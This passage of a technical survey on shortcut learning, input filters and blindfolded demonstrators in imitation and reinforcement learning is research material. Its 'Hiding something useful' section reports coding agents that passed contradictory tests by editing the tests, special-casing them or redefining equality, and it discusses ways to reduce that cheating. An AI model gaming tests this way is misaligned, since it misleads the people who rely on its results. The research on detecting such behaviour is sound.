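The filters described so far change what the learner receives, but in imitation learning a filter can also change what the demonstrator sees. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, masked part of the demonstrators' view so that they had to search for a solution, then trained the learner on the same episodes with nothing hidden. The resulting policies did much better in new mazes and with new peg shapes than policies that copied demonstrators with a full view.

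### A mask the learner never receives

The mask M affects which actions enter the training data, but not the images stored with them:

```
record:
    at every step:
        x = full observation
        the person sees M(x) and chooses action a
        store (x, a)                  # x, not M(x)

train:
    adjust π so that π(all observations so far) predicts a
```

The policy needs a memory because a person who is searching chooses the next move partly by what has already failed.

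The idea came from reinforcement learning. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained some agents to visit as much of a maze as possible and others to reach a piece of cheese. After training on 200 mazes, the explorers scored 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training mazes, while the cheese-seekers scored 38.8% lower. The route to the cheese is different in every maze, but a good way of exploring works in most of them.

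The 2023 experiments also included a mask on the learner, which failed. An agent with memory saw its own position but not the walls or cheese. It reached the cheese in 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. It could identify a training maze by bumping into walls, then follow the route it had memorised. People who play each maze only once or twice have little chance to memorise routes.

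### Maze and Heist

Zisselman and colleagues tested blindfolded demonstrators on two games from Procgen, a collection of games with randomly generated levels. In Maze, a mouse has to find the cheese. In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open matching locks and reach a gem. Twenty volunteers each played 200 training levels of each game twice, once with a full view and once seeing only a small area around their character. This area was an eighth of the screen's width across in Maze and a sixth in Heist. This gave 4,000 demonstrations per game for each view.

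Both kinds of policy came close to the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the policy that copied blindfolded players kept improving with training, while the other policy's score slowly fell. Zisselman and colleagues published these results as curves, but gave exact figures for a smaller version of the Maze experiment with 100 training levels. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten training runs.

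| Demonstrators' view | Demonstrations | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 ± 0.29 |
| Full, with extra demonstrations | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 ± 0.30 |
| Masked | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 ± 0.47 |

A score of 10 means reaching the cheese every time, so blindfolding the players raised the policy's success rate from about 34% to 64%. Blindfolded players took 52 steps on average, compared with 29 for players with a full view. The extra steps don't explain the gain, because a policy trained on even more steps from players with a full view scored only 3.65 (second row).

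However, the extra demonstrations don't control for where those steps were taken. Blindfolded players walk into dead ends and back out, so their recordings show how to recover from a wrong turn, which a player who takes the shortest path never demonstrates. Part of the gain may therefore come from recording a wider range of situations.

The scores also look less impressive next to other results on Maze. In the 2023 paper, Zisselman and colleagues list 5 as the score of a trivial policy, so the policy that copied players with a full view scored below a trivial one. Reinforcement learning agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps scored 5.6 with PPO and 8.3 with the best method.

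### Pegs of unfamiliar shapes

In the second experiment, a real robot arm held a peg and had to insert it into a matching hole. It started 10 cm above the hole, turned by a random angle of up to 60° in either direction. The demonstrators steered it using images from two cameras on its wrist. For the blindfolded demonstrations, an image model found the hole in the live video and covered its shape, so the demonstrators could see where the hole was but not which way to turn the peg.

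Blindfolded demonstrators turned the peg until it fitted. Averaged over five shapes, their demonstrations took about 149 steps, compared with 72 without the blindfold, and the arm turned through about 89° instead of 49°. Zisselman and colleagues recorded 400 demonstrations of each kind per shape, trained policies on two to five shapes, and tested them with 24 attempts on each of the ten shapes. The policies trained on blindfolded demonstrations generalised better in every combination, and their advantage was largest with the fewest training shapes. This experiment did not control for the number of steps, and the researchers made the demonstrations themselves, knowing which result they hoped for.

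They also tried a cruder blindfold that adds random noise to every pixel the demonstrator sees. These policies trained on two shapes, the square and the star:

| Demonstrators' view | Demonstrators' success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Noise up to 100 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Noise up to 170 | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
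| Noise up to 200 | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The mask raised the number of successful attempts on the two new shapes from about 9 to 47 out of 48 (24 per shape). It also helped with the square and the star, which both policies had trained on. Zisselman and colleagues attribute the gain on these familiar shapes to changes in lighting and small control errors, which a policy that searches can correct. Some of the mask's benefit therefore comes from general robustness and is not specific to new shapes.

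Hiding too much from the demonstrators can hurt performance. Under the heaviest noise, they failed 42% of the time, and the policy that copied them did worse on its training shapes than one trained with a clear view.

### The bound on task information

Zisselman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much reward the copied policy loses, on average over all tasks, compared with the best policy for each task. Leaving out constants, it is

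RH × [ E_demo + E_train + √(I·A·log(A/δ) ÷ m) + log(P·m/δ) ÷ n ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is the largest total reward in an episode, and H is the number of steps.
- E_demo is how often the demonstrator's action differs from the best one.
- E_train is how often the learner fails to reproduce a recorded action.
- I is the task information that reaches the demonstrator's decisions.
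- A is the number of possible actions, and P is the number of policies the learner can choose among.
- m is the number of demonstrated tasks, such as mazes, and n is the number of demonstrations of each.
- The limit holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

A blindfold reduces I, a mutual information measured here in bits. Suppose there are eight equally likely mazes. A demonstrator who can tell exactly which maze it is has 3 bits of task information, and one who can only narrow it down to four has 1 bit.

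The third term in the brackets covers errors on new tasks, and it grows as √(I/m). Halving the information I or doubling the number of tasks m therefore reduces the term by 29%. Halving the term would take a quarter of the information or four times as many tasks. Reducing the information is attractive in robotics, where every new task means building new equipment and recording new demonstrations.

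The full proof is less favourable to the blindfold because it adds other quantities to I under the square root. The last column below assumes that these quantities total 4.

| Change | I | m | √(I/m) | √((I + 4)/m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 200 | 0.200 | 0.245 |
| Halve I | 4 | 200 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| Double m | 8 | 400 | 0.141 | 0.173 |

When the extra quantities are included, halving I reduces the term by 18%, while doubling m still reduces it by 29%. The full version also has smaller terms that more tasks would reduce but a blindfold would not.

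The bound is far too loose to use as a numerical guarantee, though it can at most indicate which changes should help. With I = 8, m = 200, the four actions in Maze and δ = 0.05, the third term is about 0.84. Multiplying this by a limit of 500 steps gives about 420, but a policy that earns 1 for success can't lose more than 1.

The proof also makes assumptions that the experiments don't fully meet. It requires a demonstrator who always acts the same way after the same history, but 20 volunteers in the same maze will try different corridors. The number of actions must also be finite, which rules out the robot arm because it moves continuously. Zisselman and colleagues expect the first restriction to be easy to remove and the second to be harder.

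The most important condition is that the demonstrator can still solve the task. If only success counts and there is enough time to search, E_demo can be zero despite the blindfold. If speed counts, searching lowers the reward. Under MiniGrid's formula with a limit of 500 steps, the blindfolded Maze players would have earned about 0.91 and the others 0.95. In the noisy peg task, where demonstrators often failed, E_demo was clearly not zero.

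The results with moderate noise fit the bound poorly. Raising the maximum noise from 100 to 170 presumably hid more of the task, and the demonstrators searched more and succeeded almost as often. The policy should have generalised better under the bound, but its success with the plus shape fell from 96% to 58%. Searching through heavy noise may produce erratic movements that are hard to copy.

### What the learner can still see

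The term with I comes from a theorem in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The theorem covers a network whose encoder was fixed independently of the training data, and I measures the information that this encoder passes on. Zisselman and colleagues instead use I for the information in the demonstrator's mind. But their learner trains its own encoder on the full images, so it could store much more about each maze than the demonstrator knew, and their assumptions don't seem to rule this out.

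Kawaguchi and colleagues give a second theorem for encoders trained on the same data, with an extra term for how much the encoder has learned from the training set. The blindfold bound lacks this term. The second theorem is disputed, and *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) reports a failed attempt to derive the claimed scaling from it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for blindfolding than the proof is.

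A simple maze shows why the learner can still take a shortcut but has less reason to. Suppose each training maze has its own wall colour and one fork, with cheese down one branch and a dead end down the other. The learner could use the colour to recognise the maze and recall the right branch, or it could pick a branch at random and try the other if it reaches a dead end.

A demonstrator with a full view always takes the right branch. A blindfolded one takes the wrong branch half the time, then returns to the fork and takes the other. Each blindfolded demonstration therefore contains an average of 1.5 choices at the fork, of which one leads to the cheese. The two rules predict the recorded choices as follows:

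| Rule | Full-view demonstrations | Blindfolded demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise the maze and recall the right branch | 100% | 67% |
| Try a branch, then the other | 50% | 67% |

When the demonstrator has a full view, memorising mazes is clearly a better way to copy it than searching. Blindfolding the demonstrator makes the two rules equally accurate. The learner can still see the wall colour and use it to help predict actions, but memorising requires a separate fact for every maze, while searching is a single rule that works in all of them. Training is therefore more likely to settle on searching.

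In this respect the blindfold is weaker than a filter that paints all the walls grey. Its advantage is that designers don't need to identify the misleading cue in the learner's images, although they still have to decide what to hide from the demonstrator. Zisselman and colleagues did not change individual cues in the images to find out which ones their trained policies used.

### Demonstrators who already know the answer

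Covering a demonstrator's eyes does not help if he or she already knows the answer. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, showed this in a task where a robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand. The block started outside the robot's view. The team compared three ways of recording demonstrations, with 30 trials of each resulting policy:

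| Demonstrator | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saw the block directly | 50% | 33% |
| Had only the robot's view but knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Had only the robot's view and leaned over to look first | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases, the demonstrator chose a hand before the block appeared on camera, so the policy could only guess. Restricting the demonstrator's view made no clear difference until the demonstrator also had to look for the block. In the blindfold experiments, the random starting angle stopped demonstrators from remembering how to turn the peg. The Maze volunteers played every level both with and without the mask, so some may have remembered a layout, though 200 levels are hard to memorise.

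A policy that learns to search by imitation also copies the demonstrator's detours. When 80% of the demonstrations in another of the Maniformer team's tasks contained pointless pauses and detours, the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance and took 29% longer to finish. The team recommends removing these pauses and detours but keeping movements that gather information.

A demonstrator can be a program, and it doesn't need a blindfold. In *TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026), a program explored simulated homes by heading for areas it had walked around but not entered. A navigation policy trained on its routes succeeded 58% more often in new homes than one trained on shortest paths.

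In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that had access to the answer but searched as if they didn't, for example by opening the nearest cupboards first. They used the resulting 5,000 demonstrations (366 hours) to train π0.5, a robot model without memory. It succeeded in 2% of attempts at one of ten tasks and never at the other nine. Lack of memory may not be the only cause, because the tests used unfamiliar kitchens and lasted several minutes. But a policy without memory can't tell which cupboards it has already opened.

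## Why a shortcut can survive the filter

A filter F blocks a shortcut only if nothing left in the filtered input F(x) can replace the cue it removed. A shortcut survives when some rule based on F(x) earns at least as much reward in training as the intended rule, but earns less at test because a link it relies on no longer holds. HideDoor left such a rule available in the maze because the door's colour still identified the door in training.

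### A fork with three signs

Suppose an agent at a fork in a maze earns 1 for taking the branch with cheese and 0 for taking the other. A worn arrow points to the cheese, and the agent reads it correctly 80% of the time, both in training and at test. In training, the wall colour indicates the correct branch in 95% of mazes, and the position of a lamp does so in 90%. At test, the colour and lamp position are random, so each indicates the correct branch half the time. Errors in the three cues are independent.

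The best rule in training gives each sign a weight of ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is its accuracy in training, and takes the branch with the larger total. The arrow's weight is 1.39, the colour's 2.94 and the lamp's 2.20. Any two signs outweigh the third, so the agent follows the majority.

If a filter hides the colour, the agent can use only the arrow and the lamp. The lamp has the larger weight, so the agent always follows it and earns 0.90 in training and 0.50 at test. The table compares this case with one where the arrow is freshly painted and the agent reads it correctly 97% of the time.

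| Signs in view | Worn arrow: training, then test | Clear arrow: training, then test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrow, colour and lamp | 0.967, then 0.650 | 0.991, then 0.735 |
| Arrow and lamp | 0.900, then 0.500 | 0.970, then 0.970 |
| Arrow only | 0.800, then 0.800 | 0.970, then 0.970 |

With the worn arrow, hiding the colour makes the agent worse at test, even though the colour is a misleading cue. When the colour was visible, it was sometimes right by chance, and together with the arrow it could then outweigh a misleading lamp. With the clear arrow, the arrow's weight of 3.48 exceeds the lamp's, so hiding the colour is enough for the agent to follow the arrow. The same filter can therefore help or harm, depending on how well the agent can read the true feature.

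### Hiding one cue can strengthen another

The best-known evidence for this kind of substitution comes from image classification. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training images, and so did a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Both cues were wrong in only 0.25% of the images.

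Li and colleagues left the cues unmasked. One of their methods discards images until a labelled cue no longer predicts the type of car. The table gives accuracy on images distributed as in training, followed by the change in accuracy when one or both cues are misleading.

| Training | Accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
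| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

Balancing by background made the network about three times as vulnerable to a misleading object, and balancing by object made it about four times as vulnerable to a misleading background. Both methods still improved accuracy when both cues were misleading. Balancing by both cues almost eliminated the gaps but lowered overall accuracy to 71.1%, probably because few images remained. The smaller training sets may also explain some of the network's shift from one cue to the other. When Li and colleagues used image editing to vary the cues instead, vulnerability to the background barely rose (from 15.3 to 16.0 points), and the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading shrank from 69.2 to 19.4 points.

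*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this pattern by adding the cues' weights, as in the fork example. In mazes where the worn arrow and the colour are right and the lamp is wrong, the correct branch leads by 1.39 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.13. Hiding the colour subtracts 2.94, so the agent takes the wrong branch. In general, hiding a cue turns a correct choice into a mistake when the cue pointed the right way and the lead was no larger than the cue's weight.

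Alavi also proves that covering more cues with a filter never lowers accuracy on the worst combination of cues. The filter doesn't have to cover every cue. If the agent reads the true feature correctly, it gets every combination right once that feature's weight exceeds the combined weight of the misleading cues still visible. The proof assumes a linear model and cues whose errors are independent.

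Experiments with deep networks mostly find that randomising one shortcut makes the network rely more on others. Alavi pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some of the photographs, so that both cues predicted the kind of bird. Randomising the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. In the group of images with the lowest accuracy, accuracy rose from 66.5% when neither cue was randomised to 98.2% when both were. In another test with eight artificial cues, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

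These models are image classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents. In the Pong experiment with planted cues, NoCounter did no worse on new distractions than the agent that could also see the counter, so hiding one shortcut doesn't always make an agent rely on another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, points out that the usual tests would miss a substitute shortcut, because they only check whether a model avoids the shortcuts its designers already know about.

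### The outline of the mask

A mask can hide an object's appearance but still reveal its location. For example, if a MiniGrid mask turns a door into an unseen tile, the gap in the otherwise visible wall shows the door's position as clearly as the door did.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how well a network can classify images from such outlines. They took small photographs in ten categories and used standard methods to mark the pixels that mattered most to a trained classifier. They then trained a new network on only the black-and-white outlines of those regions. It identified the category almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs.

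Their analysis divides the information that a masked image x′ gives about the answer C, where M is the shape of the mask:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term on the right is the information the image adds once the mask's shape is known. The second is the information the shape provides by itself. The third is the information the shape would add once the masked image has been seen, and it is zero if the outline is plainly visible in that image.

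If C is the position of a door that may be north, centre or south, covering the door with a black patch makes the first term zero. But the patch shows where the door is, so the second term is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits and the position is still fully revealed. Drawing the same object at all three positions, so that two are decoys, reduces the second term to zero. The rectangle over Sonic's scoreboard did not have this leak because it covered the same pixels in every frame.

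The 80% figure probably overstates the danger for most filters. The outlines came from a classifier that had already learned the categories, so they contained some of its knowledge. An object detector that marks every door the same way adds less information. The risk is greatest when the mask follows an object whose position is the misleading cue. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) proposes masking the unimportant regions of a robot's images, and the edges of such a mask also move with the objects it leaves visible.

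A less conspicuous fill reduces the leak. Rong and colleagues replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little random noise. A network trained to find the replaced pixels was almost perfect when they all had one fixed colour but made many more mistakes with the noisy average. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) finds that scores based on this fill still depend on the geometry of the mask.

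Masking inside the network is riskier than masking the raw image, because a cue may already have spread beyond the masked location. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared an image classifier's internal states with and without a visual cue. At each layer, they replaced the states at the cue's original location with those from the image without it. This reversed most of the cue's effect in early layers but little of it in later ones, by which point the cue had influenced other parts of the network. The robot policy described under "Learning which inputs to hide", which masked the outputs of an ordinary image network, may have had this weakness.

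### Cues that are easy to extract

The fork example assumes that training finds the best rule for the signs in view. Real networks also favour cues that are easy to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

Its experiments gave small networks two cues. The true one indicated the answer 90% of the time, and the other was less reliable but had a larger signal. To measure bias, the researchers compared each network's reliance on the second cue with that of a statistically optimal classifier. When the second cue's signal was large enough, the networks relied more on it than on the true cue. Deeper networks were more biased, and purely linear ones showed little bias. The image classifier's bias toward larger features, described earlier, is an example.

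The accompanying theory covers a wide network with one hidden layer and relies on several approximations. It implies that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger value of a × μ, where a is the size of the cue's signal and μ measures how predictive the cue is. A cue that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has μ = 0.84. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's signal is more than about 1.5 times as large as the other's.

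The finding that linear models show little bias is consistent with the linear arithmetic for the mouse and the six dish grids. In that calculation, the cheese and the dish agreed perfectly, so many sets of weights were equally good, and the number of grids determined which one training reached. When two cues make different mistakes, a linear model has a single best set of weights, and sufficient training will approach it.

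Availability matters for filters because it affects which of the remaining cues an agent adopts. Changing a cue's availability is also milder than hiding the cue completely. In photographs of birds, removing colour from the background or blanking patches of it made networks rely more on the bird. A filter that makes the true feature larger or clearer could have the same effect without anyone having to identify every shortcut.

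*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a cue's measured availability rises as the cue becomes more predictive, so availability and predictiveness are not independent. The paper's measure can also miss a second shortcut that the network learns later in training, so a filter chosen by ranking cues with it might leave that shortcut in place.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) applies the idea to robots, giving the example of a background texture that is easier to learn than an object's shape and position. For agents trained by reinforcement learning, the most direct evidence concerns predictivity. *Spurious Tool Use* varied how often its answer tags appeared with questions that needed a web search. The agent's shortcut was strong when at least 80% of the tagged training questions needed a search, and largely disappeared at 70%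 and below.

This suggests that a filter may only need to make a cue less reliable, not remove it entirely. But 70% is well above chance, and the fork's rule would still give such a cue some weight. The threshold comes from one cue and one task, so it may be quite different for other cues or tasks.

### Tracing a hidden variable through its proxies

A causal diagram can help designers find remaining cues before they train anything. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse a university that uses a computer model to predict applicants' grades. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not their race. In this hypothetical case, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects the grade:

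```
race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
       high school → predicted grade → accuracy
            gender → predicted grade
```

To find out whether the prediction still responds to race, one proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects, and from each observation to the decision.
2. Delete the arrow from an observation to the decision if the observation adds no information about the reward once the decision and the other observations are known.
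3. Look for a chain of arrows from the hidden variable to the decision.

Gender gives the model no information about grades in this example, so its arrow is removed. The arrow from high school stays and completes a chain from race to the prediction. Everitt and colleagues call the result a response incentive, which means every optimal policy changes its decision in some cases if the hidden variable changes. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive if and only if step 3 finds a chain.

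Hiding race from the model has no effect, because race was never an input. Hiding the high school removes the link between race and the model's prediction. But race would then become useful information, so a new input that revealed it, such as a postcode, could make the prediction depend on race again.

The overhead camera may have formed a similar chain for the robot that picked up a pen without its position readings.

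The criterion can miss a shortcut that a filter allows but doesn't require, because it only covers behaviour that all optimal policies share. In the three mazes with coloured doors, an agent that sees the true door gains nothing more from its colour, so step 2 deletes colour's arrow and the diagram shows no incentive to use colour. Yet following the colour and following the door's position were both optimal in training, and the unfiltered agent failed when the colours changed. If a filter hides the true door, the shortcut becomes compulsory and colour's arrow stays, so the diagram can expose the problem. The diagram doesn't show how strongly a policy will respond, and it requires designers to know the causes in advance.

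### Hiding something useful

Removing a suspect input can also remove information that an agent needs to do its task legitimately. For example, a coding agent can use tests to learn what its program should do, but it can also use them to cheat.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by disobeying. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time on one set of 349 realistic software tasks, where each altered test required two incompatible results. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised a particular test, or redefined when two values count as equal.

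The researchers then changed what the agents could do with the test files:

| Access to tests | Cheating | Honest success on the original tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read and edit | Frequent | High |
| Read only | Stops edits to tests but not other methods | About as high |
| Hidden | Almost none | Lower |

Hiding the tests worked as a filter against cheating, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks, probably because the tests specified details that the written instructions left out. Making the tests read-only helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing them. The few agents that still passed the impossible tests without seeing them had mostly written unusually permissive programs, which doesn't look like deliberate cheating.

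Two other changes reduced cheating while leaving the tests visible. When the agents could stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%. On a set of shorter programming puzzles, stricter instructions reduced it from 92% to 1%. These 2025 results come from models that had already been trained. They show how hiding tests changes an agent's behaviour, but not what an agent would learn if the tests were hidden throughout training.

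Hidden tests don't prevent every shortcut either. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes cases where the finished solution was available elsewhere, so the agent could copy it without seeing a test. *SpecBench* (2026) describes agents that stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing a working program.

A compromise is to show the agent some tests and score it on others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) shows up to three tests per problem and hides the rest. It cautions that passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones doesn't prove cheating, since an honest attempt can also contain a mistake.

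Robot designers face the same choice. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) warns that permanently removing an input discards information that other tasks may need. It cites AC-VLA, a method that hides the wrist camera only at certain times when the gripper is closed.

### Four checks

The fork with the worn arrow shows how researchers can look for a surviving shortcut. The table gives the reward each check would produce.

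| Check | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Train on the colour alone | 0.95 |
| Train on everything except the colour | 0.90 |
| Train on everything except the colour and the arrow | 0.90 |
| Train on all three signs, then randomise the colour at test | 0.85 |
| Train on all three signs, then randomise the lamp at test | 0.875 |
| Train on all three signs, then randomise both at test | 0.65 |

Training on the suspect cue alone shows whether it is enough to earn the reward, as the scoreboard was in Sonic.

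Training the agent on the filtered input shows whether the filter has missed a shortcut. With the colour removed, the agent earns 0.90 although it can read the arrow only 80% of the time, so it must be using another cue. When the arrow is hidden too, the agent should earn 0.50 by guessing, but it still earns 0.90, so the researchers look for the remaining cue and find the lamp. Hiding the true feature matters most when that feature is easy to read, because a high reward would otherwise look like success.

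The next check is to break each correlation at test time, separately and then together. Randomising the colour lowers the agent's performance by 0.117 and randomising the lamp lowers it by 0.092, but randomising both lowers it by 0.317, because each cue can partly make up for the loss of the other. Alavi found that this redundancy can hide shortcuts from a test that changes one cue at a time. With eight redundant cues, checking for changed answers revealed no shortcut in three of five runs, while measuring the change in the network's confidence revealed all eight. The equivalent for an agent is to record its action probabilities as well as the action it takes.

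An experiment with a real robot shows why the pairings must be broken deliberately. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In training, a white background usually went with the horizontal pull. When the researchers kept the background white and varied the books, the robot succeeded 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised success to 84% without hiding the background.

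The last check compares a fixed neutral colour with random ones. One agent trains with every key painted grey, and another trains with keys given a new random colour in each episode, chosen independently of the door's position. Colour can't guide either agent to the right door. If researchers remove both filters and test with purple keys, the first agent may fail because it has only seen grey keys, while the second has practised ignoring colour. If both fail, some other cue is probably the cause.

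Researchers can check whether a mask reveals an object's position by training one agent with a flat black patch over the object and another with a patch that blends into the background. If the first agent gets much more reward in training, it may be using the outline of the patch to find the object.
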